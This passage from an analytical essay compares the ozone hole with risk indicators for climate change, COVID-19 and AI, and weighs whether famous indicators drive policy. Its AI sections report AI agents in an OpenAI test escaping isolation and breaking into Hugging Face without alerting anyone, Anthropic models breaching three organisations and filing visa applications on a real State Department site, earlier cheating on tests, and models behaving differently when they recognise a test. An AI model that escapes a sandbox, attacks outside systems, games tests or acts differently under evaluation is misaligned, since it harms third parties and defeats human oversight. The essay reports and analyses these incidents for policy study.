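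That ratio reflects two of the seven properties. The benefits were large because the harm was personal (skin cancer), and the costs were small because a remedy was available. If controlling CFCs had cost 100 times as much, the benefits would only have matched the costs, however alarming the map looked.

But substitutes for CFCs were less available in 1987 than it seems in hindsight. In a 2001 address to physicists, Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled that industry used CFCs in thousands of products and that few observers expected governments to agree on strong controls. Companies found many of the substitutes after the treaty, including new solvents for circuit boards. By contrast, The New Republic's *What the Ozone Scare Can and Can't Teach Us* reports that DuPont had researched alternatives for a decade, to prepare for its patents expiring, and had easy substitutes close at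 hand. Both accounts can be true, because a substitute that works in a refrigerator may not clean electronics. But if the treaty led companies to find some of the substitutes, their availability can't fully explain why governments agreed to it.

Grundmann also describes how an early regulation created support for a later one, which no property in the table covers. After the United States banned most CFC spray cans, American producers wanted the same rules for everyone, complaining that European competitors had an unfair advantage. This may explain why the American producers accepted international controls from 1986 while European producers still resisted.

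Grundmann's division of problems into tame and wicked has a weakness, because a problem may look tame only after someone has solved it. He himself says that ozone could turn out to be wicked if the recovery stalled. He also writes that developing countries played no role in the ozone treaty, but Benedick describes a fund, the first of its kind, that helped them comply.

### Has any indicator been shown to cause a policy?

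Nobody has shown that any of these seven indicators caused a policy. The case is strongest for the ozone hole, where the policy records are unusually good. On 18 June 1987 Reagan wrote in his diary about the ozone treaty, "Right now I don't have the answers." On 24 June he initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. The National Security Archive calls what happened in those six days "something of a mystery". Its possible explanations are Secretary of State George Shultz's lobbying, the cost-benefit analysis, and the weakness of the administration's conservatives during the Iran-Contra scandal. The State Department had also warned that, without a treaty, courts would probably force the EPA to impose cuts on American industry alone.

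The picture of the hole isn't on that list. It could still have influenced the people who lobbied Reagan, and no diary entry would record that. Historians have Reagan's notes and still can't say what changed his mind, so they are unlikely to find out how the picture affected public opinion in dozens of countries.

The comparison is limited because it covers few cases. The table has seven indicators but only four risks, because three indicators concern climate change and two concern COVID-19. Only the ozone hole preceded a treaty that largely solved the problem. If one of the four risks has a cheap remedy and one gets a successful treaty, they would be the same risk a quarter of the time by chance. Ozone also differed from the others in ways the table omits, such as the small number of producers and the head start from the American ban.

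Another weakness of the table, common in case studies, is that it includes only images that became famous. Four of the seven (57%) have a sharp change. If 40 of 70 forgotten risk graphs also had one, the share would be the same, which would suggest that a sharp change does not help make a graph famous.

The third obstacle is reverse causation, since concern and policy can make an image famous. One paper argues that this happened with the Keeling curve in the 1980s. Success can also change the order in which people remember events. In The Irish Times' *Ozone layer success story can be used to combat climate change*, the historian Juliana Adelman recalls hearing about the hole at primary school, then about the treaty, and then seeing polystyrene packaging disappear. She then corrects herself, because American consumers had cut back well before the treaty. If a historian can misremember the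 order, public memory is poor evidence that the image came first.

### What research on focusing events found

Political scientists have studied a closely related question, whether dramatic events change policy. In the best-known model, by John Kingdon, a window for new policy opens when three streams come together. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes them as recognition of a problem, development of workable proposals, and a favourable political mood. An indicator mainly affects the first stream, and the remedy belongs to the second, which may be why a famous picture of a risk without a remedy achieves little.

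Kingdon thought statistics seldom get officials' attention without "a little push", such as a disaster or a powerful symbol. He called such pushes *focusing events*. Thomas Birkland narrowed the term to events that are sudden and rare, that cause or reveal harm, that affect a particular place or community, and that officials and the public learn about at nearly the same time. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field.

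The discovery of the ozone hole fits much of Birkland's definition. The thinning took years, but the news was sudden and revealed future harm, and officials and the public learned of it together from *Nature*. Grundmann says it "focussed attention of policymakers", especially because nobody had expected it. Before then, people had pictured the ozone layer as a cloth gradually wearing thin. He thinks climate change has no equivalent, because scientists have predicted its shocks for decades and campaigners use many symbols for it.

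A sudden event can sometimes draw attention to a slow risk. Ungar (1992), in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, found that scientists' warnings about warming attracted little attention until the American drought of summer 1988, and that the public became less receptive as concern about the drought faded. Benedick recalls that some campaign groups stirred up panic that summer and magazines showed the Empire State Building half under water. He says that when ordinary summers followed, the campaigners lost credibility and their opponents hardened their positions.

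COVID-19 is a test of whether a rising case count can work like a focusing event. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) related the number of disease cases worldwide in each quarter from 1995 to 2020 to mentions of new diseases in the US Congress and the *New York Times*. COVID-19 got far more attention than any earlier outbreak, although it only partly met Birkland's definition of a focusing event because it was neither sudden nor confined to one place. But attention didn't follow case numbers across diseases. Congressional mentions rose by roughly a third with about eight extra cases of bird flu, but by only about a sixth with 685 extra cases of SARS. Bird flu killed a much larger share of the people it infected, which may account for some of the difference.

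Congress passed eleven COVID-19 laws between March and August 2020, but DeLeo and colleagues found that the laws paid for relief and testing and were not aimed at preventing another pandemic. The study ended during the pandemic's first year, when emergency spending was the obvious priority, so it can't show whether reform came later.

The broadest test found no effect of disasters on policy. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared disasters in 85 countries with governments' ratings, from 1 to 5, of their own work on reducing disaster risk. Countries with more or worse disasters than usual in 2007–2011 did not raise their scores by 2011–2015 any more than other countries did. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative. Japan's score didn't change after the 2011 earthquake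 and tsunami, while Chile, which also suffered unusually heavy losses, raised its score by 0.85.

Governments may score themselves inaccurately, and national scores can miss what towns and regions do. Nohrstedt and colleagues also measured policy while Birkland measured the agenda, so their results don't conflict. A disaster may get a problem discussed without getting it solved. If events that kill thousands of people don't reliably change policy, a picture of a risk probably won't by itself, though controlling one family of chemicals is a much narrower task than preparing a whole country for disasters.

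Media coverage may be a better guide to the ozone case. *Ozone and climate scientific consensus and leadership* (2006) analyses that coverage and concludes that the important factors are an expectation that governments will act and pressure from leading countries. An image might help create that expectation, but so could a consumer boycott or a ban in a neighbouring country.

### Action without a famous image

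Another way to test the importance of images is to start from risks that governments reduced and ask whether each had a famous image. Leaded petrol had none. Oil companies had added lead since the 1920s to stop engines from knocking, and by the 1970s doctors knew that low doses could harm children. The United States began phasing out leaded petrol partly because new cars needed catalytic converters to clean their exhaust, and lead ruins them.

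As Americans used less leaded petrol, the average amount of lead in their blood fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980. In 1985 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90%, after its economists estimated the benefits would far exceed the costs. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Lead pollution from petrol had a known cause, a harm to people's own children, a remedy, and a measurement that soon improved, but it had no single picture that the public would recognise.

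The American shoppers who gave up spray cans in the 1970s are a similar case. Benedick says they destroyed the domestic market for CFC sprays before any regulation. Bird flu is a weaker example because newspapers covered it heavily, but DeLeo and colleagues note that its slow spread gave American officials time to revise their emergency plans and the liability rules for vaccine makers.

These cases show that governments and consumers can act without an iconic image, but not that having a remedy is enough to make them act. The cases are all problems that people dealt with, and choosing only those is as selective as choosing only images that became famous. Acid rain suggests that a remedy isn't enough. Sulphur from coal-fired power stations was acidifying lakes in North America and Europe, and power companies could already fit filters called scrubbers or burn coal with less sulphur. Newspapers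 printed photographs of dying forests, but no single picture became as well known as the ozone map.

Yet the Reagan administration, which agreed to halve CFC use, spent most of the 1980s calling for more research on acid rain. Congress did not cap sulphur emissions from power stations until 1990. The cost of a cap would fall mainly on coal-burning states in the Midwest, while much of the damage was in the Northeast and Canada. With CFCs, the Americans who might pay a little more for a refrigerator would also have a lower risk of skin cancer.

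## Which numbers and events now signal AI risk to the public?

The risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have no famous picture so far, but governments dealt with leaded petrol and acid rain without one. "AI risk" covers harms as different as fraud, lost jobs and the possibility that people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Researchers, companies and a business school publish numbers that each measure part of it. In 2026, though, many people heard about the risk through news of AI programs breaking into other organisations' computers, and through warnings from people who build AI.

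### Capability, thresholds and clocks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known graph of AI capability. It plots each model's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers timed experts on software tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and worked out how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and the time horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats values above 16 hours as unreliable with its present set of tasks, so the graph can't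 show how far the newest models have advanced. The time horizon tracks a cause of AI risk, because a model that can work alone for longer can do more damage as well as more good.

Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. METR published the estimate on 5 November 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it said could help competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. Unlike the carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa, this estimate has no independent check.

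Companies also set capability thresholds at which they promise extra precautions. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale. Under OpenAI's rules, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had first treated a model as "High", the level below, only seven months earlier. It still began releasing Astra two days after the announcement, but only to selected customers and with restrictions on its cyber abilities.

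Like the time horizon, a threshold tracks a cause, and newspapers can report the date a model crosses it. But the company sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides what happens next. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds, with no common benchmark, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). A "Critical" model at one company may therefore be more or less dangerous than a model in another company's top category. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* adds that companies moved the thresholds as competition grew. Both are opinion pieces, but if the second is right, a model could stay below a threshold because the company had raised it.

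The *AI Safety Clock*, run by the Swiss business school IMD and modeled on the Doomsday Clock, represents the risk of "uncontrolled" artificial general intelligence, meaning autonomous systems that act without human oversight and could do significant harm. IMD's staff judge how sophisticated AI is, how independently it acts, and how well it can act in the world. The hands started at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024. IMD (2025) moved them to 20 minutes, in steps that included the largest single move so far, and IMD (2026) moved them to 18 in March, citing autonomous AI agents and the use of AI in weapons.

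The clock moved eleven minutes closer to midnight in eighteen months. At that pace it would reach midnight in the summer of 2028, but the date is meaningless because the clock's minutes, like the Doomsday Clock's seconds, have no defined size. The clock still stood at 18 minutes in September 2026, after AI agents had escaped a test and attacked another company. It mostly reflects the causes of AI risk, namely what AI systems can do and how little people supervise them.

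### Estimates of catastrophe

Some of the most quoted AI risk numbers are individual guesses. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work helped found modern AI, has put the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20%. Tang (2026) recounts in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance above 10% within the next decade.

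Surveys give a less selective picture of expert opinion. In 2023 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One group estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. A separate group estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because people could not control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. The second event is narrower, so it can't be more likely than the first, and either the wording or the difference between the groups must have doubled the median. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part.

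The choice of experts matters even more. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Forecasters with strong records on other questions gave 0.38%. Humans have never gone extinct, so past cases can't show which group is better calibrated. These probabilities summarise beliefs about future harm and don't measure any present cause or harm.

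Prominent people's warnings have also become more urgent. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who thinks there is a "reasonable chance" that a disaster within six months will kill very large numbers of people. The magazine calls that timescale an outlier even among people who fear such disasters, most of whom think in terms of years, and notes that this community is small and many of its premises are contested.

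### How a report becomes an incident count

Incident databases are AI's closest equivalent to a death toll. Anyone can submit reports, mostly news stories, to the AI Incident Database. Its editors decide whether each report describes harm or near-harm in which an AI system played a part and, if so, open a new incident or add the report to an existing one. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a monitor that uses software instead of editors to scan the world's news, classify articles that seem to describe an AI incident or a hazard that could become one, and group articles about the same event.

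Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Such a count shows harm, but it depends on people noticing and reporting the harm, as a COVID-19 case count depends on testing:

recorded incidents = incidents that happen × share noticed × share made public × share the database picks up

Suppose AI systems under test break out of their permitted limits 100 times in each of two years. In the first year, companies notice 20 of the breakouts and disclose half of those, all of which the database records. In the second year, they notice 40 and disclose three-quarters, so the database records 30. The count has tripled while the risk has stayed the same. Both databases also rely heavily on the press, so their counts would rise if journalists became more interested in AI.

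An annual count of AI incidents gives very different events equal weight. A fake video of a politician and an attack by hundreds of cooperating AI agents would each add one to the total. Anyone trying to tell whether the danger of losing control of AI is growing would learn little from the total and would have to read the entries.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, announced that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI concluded that the attackers were probably its own *AI agents*, programs that can carry out a series of actions on a computer without a person directing each step. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July.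 METR investigated separately and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, stresses that none of the agents tried to notify a human, and that OpenAI's account, which acknowledged that agents had cheated on tests before, came out only after an outside company had been harmed. This is the disclosure problem in the formula above. The public learned of this break-in because the victim could notice it and had no reason to keep quiet.

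Anthropic then announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). A count of incidents published in May or June would have missed these breaches. *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, published by Common Dreams, includes Google among the companies that reported hacking incidents. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026, The Epoch Times) mentions breaches of private companies, research institutions and several government agencies. It adds that in September OpenAI cancelled the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, and postponed its stock market flotation.

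The event that drew the most attention was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. He quit in early September and wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade." According to an essay on Common Dreams, the post had 153 million views in 36 hours. Views overstate the number of people reached, as do the impressions of the flatten-the-curve animation. *The AI Tipping Point*, a *TIME* cover story (Perrigo, 2026), credits the resignation with bringing AI safety to public attention. The Common Dreams essay traces the concern to July and says it peaked after Coxon's post.

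### Did opinion move after July?

To find out whether the break-in changed public opinion, a pollster would need to have asked similar samples the same question shortly before and after it. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent American surveys with random samples. All five found more negative than positive views of AI, but four had finished, or nearly finished, interviewing before the break-in became news.

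One of them, Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), was published on 16 September, but Pew interviewed the 3,488 adults on 22–28 June, so it is not an "after" reading. Pew asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited and counts independents under the party they lean towards.

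| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Democrats | 31 | 31 | 46 | 46 | 51 | 56 |
| Republicans | 45 | 45 | 59 | 55 | 50 | 49 |

Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, as ChatGPT, released by OpenAI in November 2022, became widely known. It has barely changed since. Between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, the time horizon of the best models rose from a couple of hours to at least 16, and the share of worried Americans rose from 50% to 52%. The overall share changed little because Democrats became more worried while Republicans became less so. People seem to be responding more to politics than to a measurement of AI, though Pew's question covers AI in daily life, not the danger of losing control of it.

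The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers to the same questions from February–March and from 16 June to 19 July. The second round ended three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and one day before OpenAI traced it to its agents, so it almost entirely reflects opinion before the news. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes toward AI had become less favorable after two years of improvement, but its interviews were in May, before the disclosure.

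The best available pair of polls comes from Quinnipiac University, which telephones random samples of American adults. In March 2026, 55% of 1,397 people said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 53% of 1,202 people said so in the survey of 24–27 September. The September figure comes from *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*, an article by Al-Ahed News, a partisan Lebanese outlet, but its other results match those in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

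If the wording was identical, answers to this question did not visibly change after the break-in and the warnings that followed. The September margin of error was 3.5 points. If the March margin was similar, the difference between the two polls has a margin of about 5 points (3.5 × √2), so the polls could easily have missed a true rise of two or three points, though a large rise is unlikely. By comparison, Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports an 11-point rise in the year to March, before any of these events. Still, people may think that agents attacking a software company has little to do with their daily lives, and fear AI more in other ways.

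In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. There is no March figure to compare this with. Other pollsters asked their own versions of the question, both before and after July.

| Pollster and dates (2026) | Sample | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
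| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | AI is almost certain to destroy humanity, or there is a significant or moderate risk that it will | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Ipsos for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | There is a high risk of human extinction | 33% |

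The first and third rows measure different things, since a person who thinks extinction unlikely can still be somewhat concerned about it. Comparing them could wrongly suggest that fear of extinction had almost tripled. The most comparable answers, "likely" in June and "high risk" in October, differ by six points, and they come from different populations, pollsters and wordings.

Polls about the speed of AI development can mislead in the same way. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults held that view in an AP-NORC survey on 24–28 September. This result can't be validly compared with either of two earlier polls. Comparing it with the 59% of voters in a January Fox News poll (RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) would suggest that worry rose, while comparing it with the 71% in a May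 Economist/YouGov poll (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026) would suggest that it fell.

The October Ipsos poll hints that the public noticed the intrusions. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, ahead of job losses (65%) and people becoming unable to make decisions without AI (62%). Hacking by AI was in the news all summer, but it might also have ranked first a year earlier, since stories about stolen passwords and data have worried people for decades.

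People can also be concerned about AI without ranking it as a top issue. Jain (2026), in *New poll*, found that only 6% of voters in The Argument's survey ranked AI among their top two issues, although 27% thought it would probably wipe out humanity. Fiske found the same gap for nuclear war in the 1980s. If the break-in changed anything, it may have been that 6%, so repeating the question about top issues would be more useful than another poll about extinction.

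Even perfect polls from June and late September could not have isolated the effect of the break-in, because every "after" survey in the table began after Coxon's post and after Anthropic's chief executive had publicly called for a slowdown. A change in opinion could have come from any of the three events or from their combined coverage. The weeks of publicity before *The Day After* created a similar problem.

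### What followed in politics

In late July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international cooperation on how quickly AI systems are allowed to improve themselves. Founders and chief scientists signed it in a personal capacity. Tang describes the letter shortly after the Hugging Face break-in but doesn't claim that the break-in prompted it, and a letter with that many signatures may have been in preparation for some time.

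On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. He committed the company to having outside evaluators permanently on its premises, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that warnings from current and former Anthropic employees prompted the essay. Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months", a period that would include the July incidents and much else.

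President Trump rejected calls for more regulation, arguing that the United States must stay ahead of China, and called the warnings a "hoax". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord providing for internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, and companies that break it face no legal penalty. In the AP-NORC survey, whose interviews ended the day before the signing, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But only 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, while 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

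Many Americans wanted more than the accord offered. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. In a Public First poll, 48% favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few people wanted to stop AI altogether, because most thought the United States had to compete with China and hoped for medical discoveries. It is also easy to support "independent standards" in a survey that doesn't ask what people would give up for them.

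In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He also headlined a forum on AI in Washington with Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Members of both parties proposed other bills, but Congress recessed for the November midterm elections without acting on them. METR published its findings about Anthropic two days after the vote, when election results dominated the news.

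By mid-November, according to Mother Jones, requirements for independent audits were slowly taking shape in state laws and in Congress. Anthropic had offered six METR staff employee-like access to its premises and researchers. No law required this, and the company could withdraw the offer.

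## Could an AI risk indicator have the properties that the ozone hole had?

Some people who want governments to control AI look to the ozone hole as a model. Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), a podcast episode, is about what AI policy can learn from the Montreal Protocol. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the treaty two years after the discovery of the ozone hole, and other countries joined later. The episode's description is wrong that all 198 UN member nations signed it then. The analogy with AI holds for only some of the ozone hole's seven properties.

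### Single picture

An ozone map shows the amount of one substance. The closest equivalent for AI is computation, because training a model takes a countable number of arithmetic operations, on chips that fill buildings and draw power. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A graph of the computation used in the largest training runs would show a cause of AI risk, much as the Keeling curve shows a cause of warming.

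But computation is only a loose measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so a model below the EU's threshold today may do more than an older one above it. The danger also depends on what people connect the model to and how well its safeguards work. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it, but AI has no physical quantity with such a consistent effect. Fraud, job losses and loss of control have no common unit, so anyone who combines them into one score has to choose the weights. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, a public website, avoids choosing weights by showing many indicators side by side, so it has no single picture.

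METR's time-horizon graph is a better candidate because it has one rising line and a unit that anyone can understand, hours of human work. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, argues that an official with time to follow only one indicator should arguably follow this one. But viewers disagree about whether a rising line is bad news. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a *New York Times* article, introduces the graph alongside the chip pioneer Gordon Moore's prediction, as the latest exponential curve behind a technological revolution. An investor can see a product improving where a safety researcher sees less time to prepare, whereas nobody saw progress in a growing ozone hole. The graph shows AI's capability, and so far nobody has drawn a single picture of its risk.

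### Sharp change

METR's line rises continuously, so a sharp change has to come from a threshold that someone sets. That alone doesn't rule it out as an indicator, since NASA also chose the 220 Dobson units that mark the edge of the ozone hole. OpenAI announced that a threshold of this kind had been crossed when it said GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" for cybersecurity.

However, OpenAI sells the model it is assessing, whereas NASA did not sell the products that damaged the ozone layer. A company may declare late that a model has crossed a threshold, to avoid its own restrictions, or early, because a warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises it. The date therefore reflects the company's interests as well as the model's abilities. "Critical" is also the top of OpenAI's scale, so there would be no higher threshold for a much more dangerous successor to cross.

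An AI indicator could show a sharp change that people believe in, but only if someone other than the seller sets the threshold. A public body could fix the thresholds in advance and run the tests itself. Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed something close to this in 2021, arguing that governments should routinely measure what AI systems can do.

### Personal harm

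AI already harms people in ways they can feel, and someone who has lost money to a caller with a cloned voice can see the danger without a chart. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to insure AI agents, describes the most serious cases as growing from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026.

But an indicator of fraud would not necessarily track the risk that AI systems escape human control, because nobody has shown a link between that risk and today's scams. The ozone map, by contrast, showed the same thinning layer that made people fear skin cancer. An indicator of loss of control would have to show events such as break-ins at software companies, which most people know only from the news. An AI indicator can therefore show a harm that people fear for themselves for some AI risks, but not yet for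 loss of control, the risk that worries many researchers most.

### Named cause

AI is closer to the ozone case than climate change is, because fewer companies are responsible. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments, comparable to the five companies that dominated CFC production. An identifiable company can also react quickly. Uber immediately suspended all its autonomous driving after one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018.

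*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with deepfakes, which are faked images, voices and videos. People had copied the free software for making them thousands of times before any regulator took charge, so no company could recall it. The same could happen with AI agents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models to power a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer. The worm changed its strategy as it went.

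It can also be hard to tell whether AI caused a particular failure. In November 2026 a series of outages halted US air travel and disrupted some of JPMorgan Chase's banking services. The country's top homeland security official blamed ageing computers and said the outages were not linked to cyberattacks, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). The public can identify the cause when a large developer's own agents misbehave, but often won't be able to when someone misuses a free model.

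### Available remedy

Politicians have proposed many remedies. On 23 July 2026, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley wanted AI developers to pay for the damage their products cause, as other manufacturers do. Others put more weight on independent audits.

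These proposals rest on different ideas of what went wrong. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes senators divided over whether slowing AI would hand China the lead. The heads of several AI companies want a coordinated slowdown, while Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked for faster development of defensive AI. An alarming indicator would support either demand. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (AP, 2026) reports that Democrats will have a chance to pass binding rules when they take control of Congress next year, though they would still face President Trump's opposition.

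Consumers also have no easy alternative to AI. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Susan Solomon* (2023), the atmospheric chemist says that losing customers for spray cans pushed American industry to look for substitutes. A different propellant could deliver the same hairspray. With AI, the benefit is harder to separate from the danger, because the skill that lets an agent find and fix a security flaw also lets it exploit one. AI has no agreed remedy as of 2026, but this need not be permanent, since industry found some CFC substitutes only after governments had signed the treaty.

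### Trusted measurement

California's reporting rules for self-driving cars show that a trusted measurement is possible. Companies that test the cars there must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies on the news. The database recorded at most four self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two was 0.12, so the news-based count gave almost no indication of when collisions were frequent.

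AI agents have no equivalent system. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of the recent break-ins only through independent researchers, government evaluators and voluntary disclosures by AI companies and the victims. California officials said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU, whose rules don't require an independent investigation. Globaia notes that after Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's assessment, METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it would like.

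A Dobson spectrophotometer can measure a thinner ozone layer than anyone has seen before, but METR's tasks are already too short to measure what the newest models can do. METR could add longer tasks, but it would have to pay experts to spend days on each one, and the new results might not be comparable with the old ones. Economic data can't fill the gap because they are some months out of date, as a researcher points out in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

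Researchers also disagree about what to count. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor define incidents slightly differently. The AI Incident Database had about 1,200 incidents in October 2025, while the OECD's monitor has more than 14,000 entries, according to Globaia. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds similar inconsistency in how organisations monitor, report and analyse incidents.

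*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that shows why definitions matter. Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing could not load a practice form, found the real one on a State Department website, and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. That could count as one incident or twenty, or as none, since the department processed none of the applications. AI doesn't have trusted measurement yet, but a law could make it possible by fixing the definition of an incident and giving inspectors access.

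### When the count doubles and the rate halves

Even with a fixed definition, the indicator can be a count or a rate. In this invented example, people use AI agents four times as much in the second year as in the first.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that agents carry out | 10 million | 40 million |
| Reported incidents | 200 | 400 |
| Reports per million tasks | 20 | 10 |

One newspaper could truthfully say that reported incidents had doubled, and another that the rate had halved. The count matters more to a company that any agent might attack, because the number of reported attacks has doubled. The rate is the better guide to whether agents and their safeguards have improved.

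Both figures depend on what share of incidents people report. Suppose people reported 10% in year 1, so 2,000 incidents happened, or 200 per million tasks. The 400 reports in year 2 could then correspond to very different numbers of incidents, depending on the share reported that year.

| Share reported in year 2 | Real incidents in year 2 | Real incidents per million tasks | Change in the real rate |
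|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 50 | Down by three-quarters |
| 10% | 4,000 | 100 | Halved |
| 5% | 8,000 | 200 | None |
| 2.5% | 16,000 | 400 | Doubled |

To choose between these rows, analysts would need an independent estimate of how many incidents go unreported, a count of tasks made the same way each year, and information on how serious the incidents were. A total of 400 incidents could be 400 trivial errors, or 399 trivial errors and one attack on a hospital.

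Mandatory reporting would help, but it would also raise the count. If the real number of incidents stayed at 4,000 in year 3 and a new law raised the reported share from 10% to 50%, reports would jump from 400 to 2,000 although nothing had become more dangerous. A jump like this could happen soon in the United States. The White House's AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and an official is designing the process, according to Hoefer. Whoever publishes the figures should start a new series when the rules change and warn readers not to compare it with the old one.

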